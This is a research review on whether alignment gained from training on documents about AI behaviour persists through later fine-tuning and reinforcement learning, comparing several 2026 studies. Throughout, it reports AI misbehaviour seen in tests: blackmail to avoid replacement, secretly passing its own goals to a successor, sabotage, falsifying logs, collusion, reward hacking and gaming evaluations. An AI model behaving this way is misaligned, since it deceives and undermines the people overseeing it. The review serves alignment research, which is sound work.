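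The average rate of misalignment on unfamiliar tests was 17%, compared with 41% for a model that had the same prompts during fine-tuning but had not trained on the documents. The model still picked up harmless features of the advice, such as writing in German. But the benefit did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. It worked at least as well to tell the model during fine-tuning that it was supposed to give harmful advice, then omit this instruction afterwards.

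The cheese and dispatch experiments also leave out several features of real training. In both, the competing values can be described in a few sentences and lead to clearly different choices. Aligned behaviour is harder to define, and misaligned behaviour may earn a higher reward. The experiments vary the starting weights by training copies of one pretrained model on different documents, so they do not measure the influence of the pretraining seed, which was large in the city models. The main dispatch and cheese models also did not go through the long reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that developers now use. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after such training.

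## Whether an aligned starting point survives later training

A model trained on documents about good behaviour still goes through post-training, which includes instruction training and often long reinforcement learning. If two models are unequally aligned before identical post-training, the gap between them may last, shrink or reverse. Studies from 2026 report all three outcomes.

### Changing the pretraining text about AI

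Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they replaced documents that contained blocklisted terms, about 9% of the pretraining data, with other web text. Other models got ordinary web text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a temptation and chooses either the aligned or the misaligned action.

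The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. Before post-training, the aligned documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the questions whose situations they covered and from 40% to 6% on the rest, so the model had not just memorised answers to particular situations.

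All the models then had the same post-training, which consisted of 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the first set of questions. The later tests used a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, so the prompt accounts for some of the change between the columns:

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
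|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | 73.5% | 42.6% |

The model with aligned documents throughout kept most of its advantage, with a rate of 9% against 34%. With other system prompts, the gap after post-training ranged from 22 to 29 points, compared with 36 before. Adding aligned documents only at the very end worked as well with this prompt and used about a tenth as many documents. But that model's rate rose from 0.9% to 9.4%, so post-training undid part of the initial effect.

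Surprisingly, the model given misaligned documents throughout ended up better aligned than the one given ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, the exposure has to come early or in large amounts, because models that got fewer misaligned documents near the end of pretraining stayed worse than the baseline. The explanation also seems incomplete, because the model's misalignment had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, before any post-training, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed. Each model was a single run, and the city models showed how much a pretraining seed can affect the outcome of fine-tuning, so the result may be partly due to chance.

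The advantage of the aligned documents may have lasted because post-training did little to address the behaviour being tested. Its safety examples were mostly about users asking for toxic or dangerous material, whereas the test was about deception and power-seeking by the model itself. Similarly, in the cow example, the difference between the two weights keeps its initial value when no training photograph affects it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary post-training can leave such an advantage in place, but it doesn't show whether the advantage would survive training aimed at the same behaviour.

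The documents also resembled the test closely. More general fiction, such as classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, improved the scores much less.

### Reasoning training on a larger model

OpenAI used the same collection of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or amplify the documents' effect. The three models ended with similar general abilities.

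On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions the documents did not cover. All three models also chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-weight models had, which left less room for a difference.

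The order did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. The aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores on five of seven tests based on conversations. The aligned documents led to a better score on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but the misaligned documents led to a better score on a test of concern for human well-being. Both sets of documents led to scores at least as good as those with no documents. In the agentic tests, where a model takes actions with tools, the average scores with aligned, misaligned and no documents did not differ significantly. The model with aligned documents did best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, and worst on a test of checking long documents.

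OpenAI's researchers offer several possible reasons. Both kinds of document discuss alignment at length, so the topic may matter more than whether the AI in the story behaves well. Documents about misalignment might also help a model learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning, much as Tice and colleagues suggest. Or 340 million tokens may be too few, midtraining may be too late, or fictional scenarios may be the wrong kind of text. The documents could also teach a model to recognise tests, which would improve its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

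The models may have shown no difference in the agentic tests because reasoning training erased an early advantage, or because the documents never affected that kind of behaviour. Only the first would mean that an advantage failed to persist. On most of the conversation tests, alignment improved during reinforcement learning even though nothing in it targeted safety, which would tend to narrow the gap between the models. But the models still differed on the original questions at the end, so the training had not removed every effect of the documents.

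### Reinforcement learning that rewards harmlessness

Anthropic got a more encouraging result with its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. They trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Few of these texts resembled the tests, but training on a large set with many of the stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

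That figure measures how good a start the documents can provide, not how long it lasts. To test persistence, the researchers prepared four versions of a model in the class of Haiku, Anthropic's smaller models:

| Version | Documents about the constitution | Conversations and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General |
| 2 | Yes | The same general data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of avoiding harm |
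| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's own values |

All four versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, in environments designed to reward harmless behaviour. Throughout the run, the researchers tested them with the fictional dilemmas, questions about the constitution, and an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the better-aligned versions kept their lead on all three tests. They misbehaved less and showed more actively good behaviour.

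Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two also had different conversations. The later training also pushed every version in the direction the developers wanted, so a lead can easily last if the weaker models do not catch up. In a related run without the extra alignment data, the weaker start did not catch up, since the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early.

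Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training does not cover a situation. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, while the dilemmas involved an AI agent acting on its own. The model may have treated a dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories often go. This explanation fits the result of one test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the explanation is right, a better starting point would matter most in situations that later training does not cover.

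Matching the alignment data closely to the tests mattered less than one might expect. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, misbehaviour fell to 3%. Conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set of imitation tests 28 times as large. This conflicts with the weak results from general fiction in the 6.9-billion-weight models, but the Claude models are more capable, and the stories used to train them explained the characters' reasons.

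Desiree Cho and colleagues also used Anthropic's constitution, in a study of what they call constitutional midtraining. They trained a base model with 120 billion weights on documents about the constitution, then gave it instruction training. As Baines and colleagues summarise the results, the documents helped in several settings but less when a model had to resist pressure or conflict after fine-tuning. The blackmail rate was about 18 percentage points lower than in a control model at every stage, even after further training on mathematics problems. On tests where a user pushed back over two turns or two values conflicted, the model had an advantage right after midtraining but lost it after instruction training. No model received the same content during instruction training instead, so the study does not show whether the blackmail result lasted because the documents came early in training.

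### Training that works against the documents

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested a case of this kind in *Shallow Beliefs*. Models that learn to exploit flaws in their training tasks (reward hacking) can also become misaligned in other ways, which is a form of emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that such exploits are acceptable can prevent this wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could convey the same message before that training.

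Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. The researchers next trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating.

The documents made the outcome worse. Overall misalignment, scored from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. The documents had already raised misalignment on one test before reinforcement learning began, but the final difference remained when the researchers left that test out. In models without the documents, telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misalignment.

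Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and being a bad AI, even though the text argued against it. In another experiment, they used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, a connection the model had no reason to have made already. The model adopted those positions after it learned to cheat. A starting point can therefore influence later reinforcement learning, but the result is harder to predict when the documents contradict something the model learned in pretraining.

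The special mode that O'Brien and colleagues taught their models fits this pattern, because its token had no earlier meaning. In their 120-billion-weight model, the mode also reduced the misalignment learned through reinforcement learning. But the separation was incomplete, because prompts similar in meaning to those from the harmful training could bring the misalignment back without the token.

### Alignment that reverses but leaves a trace

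A model may lose its aligned behaviour and still differ from one that never had it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for how fine-tuning changes the share of a model's answers that are aligned, S. In the simplest version, each answer is a single token, and training on one answer has no special effect on similar ones. Let aᵢ be the probability of answer i among the model's aligned answers, bᵢ its probability among the misaligned ones, and pᵢ its share of the training data. A small step of fine-tuning then changes S in proportion to

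S(1 − S)[(1 − S)Σbᵢ² − SΣaᵢ² + Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ].

The researchers call the first two terms in the square brackets the rebound force. It tends to push the model away from whichever kind of answer it now favours, and it is stronger when those answers vary less in wording. For example, Σaᵢ² is 1 if all the aligned answers use one wording and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten. The last term is the driving force, which depends on how well the training data match each kind of answer.

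For example, suppose the misaligned answers always have ten equally likely wordings. In the first two rows below, the model trains on those misaligned answers. In the last two, it trains on a single aligned wording, which is either one of its ten or the only one it uses:

| Aligned share at the start | Wordings of aligned answers | Rebound | Drive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
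| 90% | 1 | −0.89 | −0.10 | −0.99 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 1 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The first two models are equally aligned, but the one with a single wording loses its alignment more than five times as fast. The last two also start out equally aligned, but the second recovers more than five times as fast because its few aligned answers already match the training data. Earlier alignment training could leave a model in that state, with its overall rate of aligned answers back at the old level but its remaining aligned answers still in the wording it had learned.

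The rebound depends only on the model's current state, so it isn't a separate memory of pretraining. In this simple version, with no driving force, the model would move towards a balance between the two kinds of answer, wherever it started.

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on three base models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models to give safe answers, then trained them on unsafe ones. The models quickly returned to their original safety rate, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. The same happened in the other direction, with misaligned models trained on harmless answers. Models whose safe answers followed a fixed template lost their safety faster than those trained on more varied answers, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

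A third stage repeated the first. To make the comparison fair, the researchers started it from checkpoints where the safety rate was close to its original level. Models with a longer first stage relearned the safe answers faster, although the first stage no longer showed in their overall behaviour. The researchers call this rehearsal priming, and they also found it for the tone of film reviews and for emergent misalignment. A misaligned model that seems to have recovered may therefore need only a few harmful examples to become misaligned again.

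These results are consistent with the formula, but the researchers could not measure the two forces directly in language models. The derivation assumes that the effect of training on one answer on the others stays roughly stable, which resembles lazy training. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning on limited data. As with the rapid recovery that Rao and colleagues examined, differences in answer length may account for some of the speed. Matching answer lengths across all three stages would test this.

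### Which differences could explain the conflict

The main experiments differ in nearly every part of their design:

| Study | Documents | Later training | Advantage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Scenarios like those in the test | Conversations and pairs of answers | Yes, on two-choice questions |
| OpenAI | The same kind | Reasoning, with no safety training | Yes on two-choice questions, no on average in agentic tests |
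| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution | Rewards for harmlessness | Yes, including in agentic dilemmas |
| Cho and colleagues | Claude's constitution | Conversations, then mathematics | Yes on blackmail, no under pressure or conflict |
| Jose and Stastny | Defences of reward hacking | Rewards for cheating | No, worse than without documents |

The first two studies conflict less than they seem to. They used the same kind of document, and on the same questions they found the same order. The OpenAI experiment mainly added tests that the smaller models could not have handled. The amount of text probably doesn't explain OpenAI's weaker result, since the 6.9-billion-weight models that got their documents late used about 500 million tokens, not many more than OpenAI's 340 million. But OpenAI's model was more capable and had much more demanding post-training, and either difference could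 have reduced the effect.

The real disagreement is between OpenAI and Anthropic about agentic tests. The content of the documents could explain it, since OpenAI's were about various fictional AI systems in particular situations, whereas Anthropic's described the character of the assistant the researchers later tested. The kind of reinforcement learning could also explain it, because rewards for harmlessness may preserve or build on a good start while rewards for correct answers do neither. The Charter documents also gave less of an advantage after reinforcement learning.

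The studies may disagree partly because they used different tests. Aligned documents reduced blackmail in all three studies that measured it, including OpenAI's, where they made little consistent difference on other tests. Blackmail by an AI that faces replacement is a familiar kind of story, so a model's expectations about how AI systems behave may matter more in that test than when it checks a long document or tries to pass a coding test. Anthropic's dilemmas were all similarly dramatic, though its automated assessment was broader.

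The most useful comparison would train separate copies of one base model on OpenAI's documents, Anthropic's documents, and unrelated text of the same length. Each copy would then go through either reasoning training or harmlessness training, with several seeds, and every resulting model would be evaluated on both companies' tests. If models trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage in agentic tests after reasoning training, but models trained on the fictional scenarios did not, the content of the documents would be the likely cause. If both groups lost their advantage after reasoning training but kept it after harmlessness training, the likely cause would be the later training.

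The researchers would also need to run the tests before reinforcement learning, to tell whether an advantage had faded or never existed. They could give another set of models the same documents after reinforcement learning instead of before it. If those models did equally well, the benefit would come from the documents' content, regardless of whether they were part of the starting point. Finally, if models ended up behaving alike, the researchers could train them on a small number of aligned examples. If those that had started with aligned documents learned faster, that start would have had a lasting effect that the behavioural tests had missed.
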